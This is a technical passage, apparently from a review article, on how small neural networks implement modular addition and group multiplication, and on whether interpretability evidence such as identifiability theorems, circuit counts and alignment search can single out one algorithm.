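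In one experiment, Swaroop extracted the algorithm from networks that could not add unseen pairs of numbers. For each neuron, Swaroop kept only the main frequency and the phases, and replaced the weights with ideal waves of equal strength and no offset. In networks trained with 30 per cent of their labels wrong, this raised average accuracy on unseen pairs from 0.4 to 95.8 per cent. When a network trained on correct labels had just memorised its training examples, the same procedure raised its accuracy from zero to 85 per cent. Applied to random weights, the procedure gave only chance accuracy.

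Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The memorising networks' frequencies and phases do contain most of the solution, but the extraction procedure also helps by making all the waves clean and equally strong. When Swaroop kept the strengths and offsets that the memorising networks had learned, the extracted networks reached only 37 to 63 per cent accuracy. The tanh networks performed at chance under the standard procedure, perhaps because it deletes the offsets they need. Whether a memorising network already has the algorithm depends on whether having it means containing the right frequencies and phases or being able to add.

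### When do two computations count as one algorithm?

Zhong and colleagues and their critics disagree mostly because they compare different things. Zhong and colleagues explicitly define the Pizza by the pattern of its scores, not by the circuit that produces them, because many circuits produce the same pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the inputs to the first layer's neurons, and McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy of the whole network. The same set of networks can count as using one algorithm or several, depending on which of these is compared.

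| Level of description | What the networks share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | a main frequency, and usually an output phase equal to the sum of the input phases | square or smooth waves, equal or unequal input phases, second-order waves in some transformer neurons |
| A group with one frequency | circles for a and b, combined into a wave in a + b | a disc in MLP-Add and most transformers, a torus in MLP-Concat |
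| The scores from one group | a peak at the right answer | whether the peak shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite |
| The whole network | a sum of waves that all peak at the right answer | which frequencies, and whether there are a few or nearly all of them |

A description that includes every weight is too detailed to be useful, because no two networks trained from different seeds would share an algorithm. One that includes only the answers is too coarse, because all networks with perfect accuracy would share the same algorithm, including a network that works as a look-up table. The scheme of McCracken and colleagues avoids this second problem by excluding a network whose neurons each respond to a single memorised pair. But it doesn't predict which pairs a network will get wrong when part of it is damaged.

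When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A to one circle, its errors fell on particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza's formula predicts. This is a good reason to keep the distinction, because we need to know whether a network's scores contain the extra factor to tell which inputs are fragile. The distinction can be ignored if we only want to know which frequencies the network depends on.

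"The same up to a change of coordinates" is too strong a description of what these networks share. The points of the torus span four dimensions and those of the disc span only two, so no invertible linear map carries one onto the other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest a weaker form of universality, in which networks learn either one common shape or a linear projection of it. Adding the two circles' coordinates turns the torus into the disc, but this cannot be reversed. An analyst can read a and b separately from the first hidden layer of MLP-Concat. In a pure disc, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are the same point, so the analyst cannot tell which number came first.

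## What do networks learn for groups other than modular addition?

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements. In a group, (ab)c always equals a(bc), one element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. In many groups, ab can differ from ba, and the elements do not lie in sequence around a circle. Power and colleagues saw grokking on one such group, the rearrangements of five objects, and *Learning words in groups* (2025) reports that small networks learned every group it tested once they were wide enough.

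The six rearrangements of three objects form the smallest group in which order matters, and they are a useful first example of what replaces the circles.

### Rearrangements as matrices

Suppose three objects stand in places 1, 2 and 3. Let t swap the objects in places 2 and 3, and let r move each object to the next place, with the object in place 3 moving to place 1. Write ab for "first b, then a". Then tr swaps the objects in places 1 and 3, but rt swaps those in places 1 and 2.

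Now draw the places as the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with corner 1 at (1, 0), corner 2 at (−½, √3/2) and corner 3 at (−½, −√3/2). Every rearrangement moves the triangle onto itself. For example, r turns it by 120 degrees and t reflects it in the horizontal axis. Each of these movements is a 2 × 2 matrix, and combining two rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. A function ρ that assigns an invertible matrix to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab) is a representation of the group. (Researchers also call a network's activation vectors representations, as *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) points out. In this section the word always means the matrices.)

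The matrices depend on which axes we choose. Instead of horizontal and vertical axes, we could use the arrows from the centre to corners 1 and 2. Corner 3 then has coordinates (−1, −1), because the three arrows add up to zero. The table gives the matrices for both choices of axes, with semicolons separating the rows.

| Element | Horizontal and vertical axes | Axes through corners 1 and 2 | Trace |
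|---|---|---|---|
| identity | [1, 0; 0, 1] | [1, 0; 0, 1] | 2 |
| t | [1, 0; 0, −1] | [1, −1; 0, −1] | 0 |
| r | [−½, −√3/2; √3/2, −½] | [0, −1; 1, −1] | −1 |
| tr | [−½, −√3/2; −√3/2, ½] | [−1, 0; −1, 1] | 0 |

In either column, the matrix for t times the matrix for r gives the matrix for tr. This works for any change of basis M, because

(Mρ(a)M⁻¹)(Mρ(b)M⁻¹) = Mρ(a)ρ(b)M⁻¹ = Mρ(ab)M⁻¹.

We therefore cannot determine from the group's multiplication table which version is right. If we also require every matrix to preserve lengths, as those in the first version do, M must be a rotation or a reflection, possibly combined with a change of overall size. This freedom is separate from the symmetries of the residual stream, since M acts on the triangle's two coordinates, not the network's 128.

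The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is the same in both versions because tr(MAM⁻¹) = tr(AM⁻¹M) = tr(A) for any invertible M. The trace of ρ(g), written χ(g), is the character of the representation. For the triangle, it is 2 for the identity, 0 for each of the three swaps and −1 for each of the two cycles. The character determines the representation up to a change of basis.

The triangle representation is irreducible, meaning no single change of basis splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. The group has two other irreducible representations, both made of single numbers. One assigns 1 to every element, and the other, the sign, assigns 1 to the identity and the two cycles and −1 to the swaps. The 3 × 3 matrices that permute three coordinates do split, because they all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) fixed. On the plane perpendicular to that vector, they act as the triangle representation.

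### Scoring answers with characters

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The MLP multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The unembedding holds ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate c, and scores the candidate by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is χ(abc⁻¹).

A character is never larger than its value at the identity, and abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab. So the right answer always gets the highest score, although it may share it. For a = t and b = r, the right answer is the swap of places 1 and 3:

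| Candidate c | Triangle character | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap of 1 and 3 (correct) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the other two swaps | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| the identity and the two cycles | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sign alone does not distinguish the right answer from the other swaps, but adding it to the triangle character increases the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer from 2 to 3.

Modular addition is a special case. At frequency k, the representation sends a to the 2 × 2 rotation by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The trace of a rotation is twice the cosine of its angle, so χ(abc⁻¹) becomes 2 cos w(a + b − c), which is the score that Nanda and colleagues found. The key frequencies are irreducible representations, and the scores from several of them add up at the right answer, as those from the sign and the triangle do. When the order in which a group's elements are combined matters,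 some of its representations are matrices with several linked entries instead of single frequencies, as *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes.

Chughtai and colleagues tested the account mainly on the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Their MLP had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and separate embeddings for a and b, and it grokked consistently across 50 seeds. This group has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one. The standard representation, which corresponds to the triangle, places five corners at equal distances from one another in four dimensions, so its matrices are 4 × 4.

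In the network studied most closely, only the characters of the sign and standard representations contributed to the scores. Together they accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation, and keeping only these two parts cut the test loss by 70 per cent. The embeddings lay almost entirely within a 17-dimensional subspace of the 120 available dimensions, spanned by the entries of the two representations (one dimension for the sign and 16 for the standard). Of the 128 neurons, 7 used only the sign representation, 119 only the standard, and 2 never fired. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that varied with ρ(ab), where ρ is the standard representation, raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depended on ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone did not change the loss.

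The team could also read the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. This is weaker evidence that the network multiplies matrices than the small error suggests. Each entry of ρ(ab) is a weighted sum of the characters χ(abc⁻¹) over the candidates c, and each score is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. So if the scores follow the characters, a linear map can extract ρ(ab) from the neurons, however the network computed the scores. The measurements did not establish how the ReLU neurons carry out step 2. For the standard representation, only 11 per cent of the variation in the neurons came from ρ(ab), and another 12 per cent matched no term in the algorithm.

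The results held across seven groups, in both MLPs and transformers. The groups were two cyclic groups, the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the groups of all permutations of five and of six objects, and the group of even permutations of five objects. On average, each network's own key representations accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variation in its embedding and unembedding. An ablation that kept only the predicted parts lowered the test loss for the three permutation groups but raised it for the cyclic groups, in the worst case from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.25.

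### Different seeds, different representations

The representations a network learns depend on its seed. Over the 50 seeds for five objects, the sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks had two key representations, but some had more, and transformers consistently learned fewer than MLPs. The order in which networks learned them also varied, although the sign representation usually came first. In the network studied most closely, the sign representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. One run learned its representations so far apart in training that it grokked in two separate stages.

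Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak universality, in which all the networks draw on one family of solutions, and count against strong universality, in which they all learn the same features and circuits. As with key frequencies, a rotation can't align two networks that have no irreducible representation in common. Every linear alignment of their embeddings scores zero, because the entries of two different irreducible representations are uncorrelated over the whole group. Networks trained from different seeds overlap more often here than in modular addition, because the permutations of five objects have six useful representations, while addition modulo 113 has 56 frequencies.

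The team expected networks to prefer low-dimensional representations, but was puzzled by how they chose between the two four-dimensional ones. Networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, even though the product gives better performance for the same weight norm.

### A second reading of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of MLP to multiply permutations of five and six objects, but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. In their account, each neuron tests whether the product belongs to a particular set of permutations.

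These sets come from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. For example, the two rearrangements of three objects that leave place 3 alone form a subgroup. Multiplying both by the same element gives a coset. Multiplying from the left gives rearrangements that all send place 3 to the same place, and multiplying from the right gives rearrangements that all send the same place to place 3.

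A neuron can use cosets to test whether ab sends place j to place i. This happens exactly when b sends j to some middle place and a sends that place to i. The test assigns the values 1, 0 and −1 to the three places. The neuron's left input is the value of the place that a sends to i, and its right input is minus the value of the place that b sends j to. The inputs sum to zero exactly when these two places are the same. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, and its output weights lower the score of every candidate that sends j to i.

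Each of the three places can go to any of three places, so there are nine such neurons. For a = t and b = r, three of them fire:

- the neuron for "1 goes to 1", with strength 1;
- the neuron for "2 goes to 1", with strength 2;
- the neuron for "2 goes to 3", with strength 1.

The right answer, the swap of 1 and 3, does none of these things and loses nothing. The identity and r each lose 1, and the other three candidates each lose 2. A single neuron misses the cases where its two inputs sum to a negative number, but other neurons cover them. Stander and colleagues describe the same arrangement for five objects, using the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

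To find such neurons, they checked every subgroup (156 for five objects and 1,455 for six) and measured how much each neuron's inputs varied within that subgroup's cosets. In 228 networks, more than 99.2 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and the vast majority varied almost not at all within them. In 126 of the 128 five-object networks, removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged. In the other two, accuracy fell to 98 and 99 per cent.

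### Which findings separate the two readings?

The match between scores and characters fits both accounts. For the triangle, χ(abc⁻¹) is the number of places that ab and c send to the same destination, minus 1. When ab is a swap, the correct candidate matches it in all three places and gets 2, the other swaps match it in none and get −1, and the remaining candidates match it in one and get 0. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore produce scores that resemble characters without multiplying any matrices. The nine-neuron circuit does this, and its scores for t and r have a correlation of 0.89 with the triangle characters.

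| Finding | Matrix multiplication | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Scores correlate with characters | explained | explained |
| Removing the parts that the account identifies ruins accuracy | explained | explained |
| Neuron inputs are constant on cosets | not explained | explained |
| Output weights agree between neurons for the same coset, but not for related subgroups | not explained | explained |
| Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation | explained | explained only in part |

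The fourth row is based on correlations between the output weights of neurons in the same network. The average correlation was 0.81 for neurons tied to the same coset and about zero for neurons tied only to subgroups of the same type, even though those neurons often share a representation. For the last row, Stander and colleagues proved that a function constant on cosets can contain only certain representations. It can still contain several, usually including the trivial one, so the theorem doesn't explain why each trained neuron contains exactly one.

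Stander and colleagues also made some changes to the trained networks that should damage a coset circuit and others that should leave it intact. Swapping the embeddings for a and b reduced accuracy to 1 per cent. Reversing the sign of one neuron input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They regarded this result as strange and not one that matrix multiplication would predict.

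These tests turned out not to distinguish networks that use cosets from networks that don't. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so its networks cannot use true cosets (the approximate cosets of modular addition are a looser notion). Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before. An intervention with the wrong effect can refute an explanation, but one with the predicted effect offers little support if networks that work differently would respond in the same way.

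### One circuit behind both readings

Wu and colleagues then looked for the structure that both earlier accounts had missed. In the three-object example, the coset account doesn't require the values 1, 0 and −1, since 3, 2 and 1 would cancel in the same cases. But 3, 2 and 1 have a non-zero average, which brings in the trivial representation, and neurons in trained networks don't use it. Values that add up to zero are the positions of the triangle's corners when projected onto a line through its centre.

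Wu and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. The matrices of the representation permute a small set of points, such as the corners of the triangle, and each neuron's input comes from projecting these points onto a direction **a**. There is a neuron (or a group that acts as one) for every ordered pair of points. On this account, a neuron is constant on cosets because all the rearrangements in a coset send a given corner to the same place, and it uses only one representation because the corners belong to that representation. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must be a projection of this kind, so each earlier team had found half of the description of a single neuron's input. The new result is that the neurons together cover all pairs, and that those using the same representation share the same **a**.

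This also explains the effect of the absolute value. ReLU(x) is (x + |x|)/2, and the x terms cancel when summed over the whole set of neurons. Using |x| instead of ReLU therefore doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of a network that is already right almost everywhere.

The number of neurons required may explain why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations more often than the other. The smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for its product with the sign, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. In a network with 128 neurons, the second circuit would take up most of the hidden layer. Across all the representations of the group of permutations of five objects, the order in which networks learn them, from most to least often, follows the size of this smallest set rather than the dimension.

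To test how complete each explanation was, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof of accuracy. The steps are:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised copy of the trained network.
2. For each input pair, find a lower bound on how far the right answer leads in the copy.
3. Find an upper bound on how much the real network's scores could differ from the copy's, in a way that could change the answer.
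4. Count the pairs for which the lead exceeds the difference. The real network must answer these correctly.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy, so a proof about its accuracy is evidence of understanding only if it takes less work than that. The new account saves work because the copy's score for z, given inputs x and y, depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The right answer therefore beats the best wrong answer by the same margin for every pair, and a single run of the copy is enough to find that margin.

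For 100 networks trained on five objects, all with perfect accuracy, the results were:

| Method | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Projected points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

The average for projected points combines very different results. The method proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, and proved nothing for about half. Many of the networks it failed on did not fit the explanation, either because **a** varied between neurons or because some pairs of points were missing. Those with a varying **a** also had a higher loss and a larger weight norm, so they may have reached a poorer solution.

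The bound of zero for the coset account could reflect a loose proof rather than a false account. The account doesn't specify the neurons' exact values, so the proof has to assume the worst about them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A good bound is still strong evidence for an explanation. All 100 networks had both of the properties that the earlier teams reported, yet about half remain unexplained, so finding those properties in a network is not enough to establish how it works.

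The direction **a** matters for comparing seeds. Suppose two networks use the same representation and the same set of points, but one projects onto **a** and the other onto **a′**. The inputs to their neurons are then the vectors ρ(x)**a** and ρ(x)**a′**. A matrix L that maps the first to the second for every x must commute with every ρ(g). For the standard representation, only multiples of the identity do that, so L exists only if **a′** is a multiple of **a**. The Procrustes score between the two sets of neuron inputs and every canonical correlation equal the absolute cosine of the angle between **a** and **a′**. This value would average about 0.42 for random directions in four dimensions, and it is zero for perpendicular ones. Two networks could therefore run this circuit with the same representation and answer every pair correctly, even though no linear map aligns their inputs to the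 hidden layer.

### Multiplication without inverses

All these accounts rely on inverses, because the score for c involves c⁻¹. In multiplication modulo a composite number, some numbers have no inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both leave remainder 12, so no later step can undo multiplication by 3. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*. They trained a transformer with the architecture of Nanda and colleagues on 30 per cent of the full multiplication table, mainly for modulus 165 (3 × 5 × 11), and it grokked.

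In modular multiplication, numbers can still have inverses within smaller classes, each made up of the numbers that share the same largest factor with the modulus. Modulo 15, the numbers whose largest shared factor is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any two of them gives another member of the class, and 6 acts as the identity. For example, 6 × 9 = 54, which leaves remainder 9. The inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which leaves remainder 6. Every such class is a group when no prime divides the modulus twice. This fails modulo 4, because 2 is the only member of its class and 2 × 2 leaves remainder 0, which is outside the class.

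Chen and colleagues propose that the network first finds the class of the product ab, then scores each candidate c in that class with characters of abc♯, where c♯ is the local inverse of c. For 4 × 3 modulo 15, the candidate 12 has local inverse 3, so its score uses the character of 4 × 3 × 3 ≡ 6. Because 6 is the identity of the class, 12 gets the highest possible score.

They ordered the embedding separately within each class and took its Fourier transform. A few frequencies dominated in each of the five largest classes. They then used those frequencies to predict the network's scores for candidates in the correct class.

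| Largest factor shared with 165 | Numbers in the class | Key frequencies | Share of the embedding's power | Share of variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |

The larger classes are more convincing evidence, because a few waves can describe almost any pattern over a handful of numbers. In the largest class, the fit leaves almost 29 per cent of the variation in the scores unexplained. The fits also compare only candidates within the correct class, so they don't test how the network finds that class. The evidence for that step is that one head's attention weights form blocks that follow the classes, while the other three heads show finer patterns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence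 is correlational. They did no ablations, and in the account of five objects even interventions failed to distinguish between the rival explanations.

The classes also share directions in the embedding. Over ten seeds, about ten directions captured 95 per cent of the variation in the whole embedding, too few for each of the eight classes to have its own set. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classes share frequencies. The non-zero multiples of 15 form a cycle of ten under multiplication, and a cycle of the same length is a factor of several larger classes. In one neuron that Chen and colleagues plotted, the classes for 3 and 5 had the same frequencies along this cycle.

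The division into classes persisted across seeds and with the moduli 143 and 154, but the dominant frequencies within the classes changed from seed to seed. The classes follow from the multiplication table, so there is reason to expect them in any network that learns the task. Any set of frequencies that distinguishes the members of each class fits the table equally well.

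## Can the evidence single out one basis or one algorithm?

The matrix account and the coset account of the same group networks each passed the tests its proponents chose, but neither was complete. Would better evidence always rule out all but one explanation? A feature of a network is identifiable if the evidence determines it, either uniquely or up to a stated set of changes. Some theorems show that a network's outputs determine its last layer of activations up to a linear map. Others show that an analyst can match almost any network to almost any algorithm if the comparison allows enough freedom.

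### What the outputs determine

Many networks turn the input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers and score each possible answer y by the dot product f(x) · g(y), where g(y) is a vector specific to that answer. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, f(x) is the final vector at "=" and the vectors g(y) come from the unembedding.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks give the same probabilities for every input, then f₁(x) = A f₂(x) for a single invertible matrix A. The proof is short:

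1. For any answers y and z, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x) · (g(y) − g(z)), because the softmax denominator cancels.
2. The probabilities agree, so f₁(x) · (g₁(y) − g₁(z)) = f₂(x) · (g₂(y) − g₂(z)).
3. Choose M pairs of answers and write their difference vectors as the columns of matrices L₁ and L₂. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ f₂(x), and the matrix in front is the same for every x.

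The last step works only if the difference vectors span all M dimensions, a requirement that Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. K possible answers give at most K − 1 independent differences, so K must be at least M + 1. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) argues that diversity is best treated as a condition on the model, because the data rarely rule it out once there are enough labels.

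Even under ideal conditions, the theorem does not guarantee agreement up to a rotation, because A may also stretch the space. It also covers only the last activations, so it does not distinguish the look-up table in the pentagon example from the network that adds angles.

### Does a grokked network meet the conditions?

The networks in this literature have too few answers to meet the diversity condition. Addition modulo 113 has 113 answers, so at most 112 independent differences, but the residual stream has 128 dimensions. Schiffman's transformers have the same width and only 53 answers. A larger modulus would not help much, because a network with five key frequencies uses only about ten directions to score its answers, and weight decay shrinks the rest towards zero.

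We can see what goes wrong by adding a third coordinate, height, to the pentagon example and keeping all five output arrows flat. An activation's height then has no effect on any score, so it can depend on a and b in any way, including ways that no linear map could carry from one network to another.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to such cases. They project the activations and the output vectors onto the subspaces that contribute to the dot products, and prove that two networks with the same probabilities, even if their widths differ, agree on those subspaces up to an invertible linear map. For the five-frequency transformer, this would determine about ten dimensions up to such a map and leave the others unconstrained.

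The other condition, identical probabilities, is the more serious obstacle. Grokked networks give the same right answer but rank the wrong ones differently. In the earlier example modulo 7, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.623 at frequency 1 and −0.223 at frequency 2. The task doesn't supply a common target either, because the right answer has probability exactly 1, which softmax cannot produce from finite scores. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that the best possible encoder recovers the underlying variables up to a linear mixture, but it assumes that the true probabilities are a softmax of a linear function of those variables, which is not the case for exact arithmetic.

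*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two networks give nearly equal probabilities, whether a linear map must bring their activations close depends on how we measure "nearly". The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the difference in log-probability, weighting each answer by the probability the first network gives it. Disagreements about very improbable answers barely affect this average, so two networks can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map brings their activations close.

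Two networks that do modular addition can have nearly identical output probabilities even when their activations are uncorrelated. Suppose one adds modulo 7 using only frequency 1, the other uses only frequency 2, and both multiply their scores by 20. Each gives the right answer a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the KL divergence between their outputs is 0.018. If both double their scores, the divergence falls to 0.00002, but the distance between their scores doubles from about 53 to 106. Every canonical correlation between their activations is zero in both cases.

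Nielsen and colleagues prove that closeness in the scores themselves does guarantee a high average canonical correlation. They also bound the squared distance between scores by the KL divergence multiplied by 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability that either network gives to any answer. For a test loss like that of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, τ is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the factor is roughly 700 billion. A divergence of one in ten million would then guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 70,000. Two networks with five equally strong waves each, and none in common, would fall within that bound, since their squared distance would be about 25,000.

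The theorem therefore allows different seeds to learn different key frequencies, but it implies that their output probabilities must then differ somewhere. An analyst could even find a network's key frequencies without examining its internals, by taking the Fourier transform of its log output probabilities. The full output probabilities thus determine the frequencies, which the correct answers alone do not, but they don't determine how the network computes those probabilities.

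### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. They trained MLPs to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it for explanations using both of the methods common in the field.

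One search tested every possible circuit, or part of the network, by deleting all other neurons and connections and running what remained. It kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, it then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate so that the interpretations were consistent from layer to layer.

The other search began with algorithms, the 56 formulas for XOR with at most three levels of AND, OR and negation. For two of them, the team looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as the formula's intermediate values would.

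A made-up network shows why one circuit can have several readings. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes 2a + b, so its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. To read it as a gate, we choose a cut between low and high values:

- a cut just above 0 makes it "a OR b";
- a cut in the middle makes it a copy of a;
- a cut just below 3 makes it "a AND b".

A second neuron computes a + 2b, which we can read as OR, as b or as AND. The next layer adds the two activations, divides by 3 to get a + b, and computes XOR from that. We can describe the first layer as OR with AND, as AND with OR, or as copies of a and b. XOR follows from any of these pairs, so all three descriptions are consistent with the network on all four inputs.

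In the real XOR network, 85 circuits computed the function perfectly, with an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The search that began with algorithms found 159 more, including perfect matches for both formulas. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which gates the network uses or where they are.

As the width of each hidden layer rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one explanation in the algorithm search, and none did in the circuit search. The counts are, if anything, too low, because Méloux and colleagues had to skip the largest circuits. They also trained a bigger MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers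 alone.

These counts don't carry over directly to grokked transformers. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise added in training, and a circuit counted as valid if it got the answers right, even if nobody had shown that removing it would destroy the behaviour. The account of modular addition has to fit 12,769 input pairs, reproduces the scores as well as the answers, and survived ablations in both directions. In Méloux and colleagues' data, networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that a more demanding task narrows the possible explanations. Still, passing a test is weak evidence for an explanation until we know how many rivals would pass it too.

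### Matching any network to any algorithm

The interventions in the algorithm search are swaps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies them using a task with four input items. The answer is yes if the first two items and the last two items are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. One candidate algorithm first checks whether the left pair is equal, stores the result, and then finishes the task.

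To test it, take a base input in which both pairs are equal, so the answer is yes, and a source input in which the left pair is unequal. If we run the algorithm on the base input but replace its stored result for the left pair with the one from the source, the answer becomes no. If the network works the same way, some part of its activation holds the left result, and replacing that part with its value from the source run should also change the network's answer to no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

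The part of a layer that holds the result may not be a set of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for it in rotated coordinates. The method multiplies the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix, swaps a fixed number of the new coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's, and the researchers then test the match on new inputs.

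Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if any invertible map can take the place of the rotation. They proved that the test then becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- from every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer;
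- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare;
- the network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because every input produces a distinct activation, the map can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and write the value into one coordinate. It keeps everything else in coordinates that the swaps don't change. After a swap, the inverse map has to send the new combination to an activation from which the network gives the algorithm's answer, and the third condition ensures that such an activation exists. The map itself therefore performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

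The theorem does not apply to some grokked networks because they discard information. A one-layer transformer with constant attention, for example, does not keep the order of a and b at "=". No map, however complex, can recover that order, so an algorithm that stores the value of a by itself at that point fails the test. This rules out only algorithms that need the lost information.

In experiments, gradient descent can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues trained MLPs with three layers of width 16 on the comparison task. With a rotation, the match for the left comparison became much worse in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. With a flexible nonlinear map, the match was almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the map. Nonlinear maps also reached more than 80 per cent on networks with random, untrained weights. But an algorithm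 that copies the first item stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, which the team attributes to the limited capacity of the maps it tried.

The team then tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was to read a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and name the recipient. Only the two largest models learned it. Nonlinear maps still aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of all four sizes, even before any training. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

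However, the maps had low accuracy on sentences containing different names from those used to fit them. A map that works only for particular names does not describe how the model handles names in general. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore one way to detect a map that does the computing itself, although the theorem does not establish when this will work.

### Why restrict the map to a rotation?

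A nonlinear map can move the corners of a pentagon independently, so it could send each corner of the frequency-1 pentagon to the corner with the same label in the frequency-2 pentagon. If such maps were allowed, any two solutions of modular addition would count as the same. A rotation moves all the corners together, so a comparison that allows only rotations can find that two solutions differ.

The result of a swap depends only on which subspace we swap, and specifying a plane in 128 dimensions takes 2 × 126 = 252 numbers. Addition modulo 113 has about 163 million combinations of a base pair and a source pair. These combinations are not independent tests, but if swapping one plane gives the correct result for nearly all of them, this is unlikely to be due to chance.

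The restriction could be testable and still be wrong, but the architecture provides one argument for it. The matrices that read the residual stream can only form weighted sums of its coordinates, so they can directly read a variable stored along fixed directions, but not one that takes a complicated function to extract. In a network with normalisation, the rotations are also the changes of basis that leave behaviour the same, so allowing them corrects for an arbitrary choice of coordinates without adding any computation.

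Some experimental evidence also favours linear storage. In the largest Pythia model, a rotation's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, which began to appear around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including the start. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear storage intuitively more plausible, but that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. However, the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have supplied part of the solution.

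A method restricted to rotations can handle a circle, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can align that plane with two coordinates, but it cannot straighten a curved surface that winds through many dimensions. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found nonlinear storage of this sort, so whether to restrict the method to rotations may depend on the feature.

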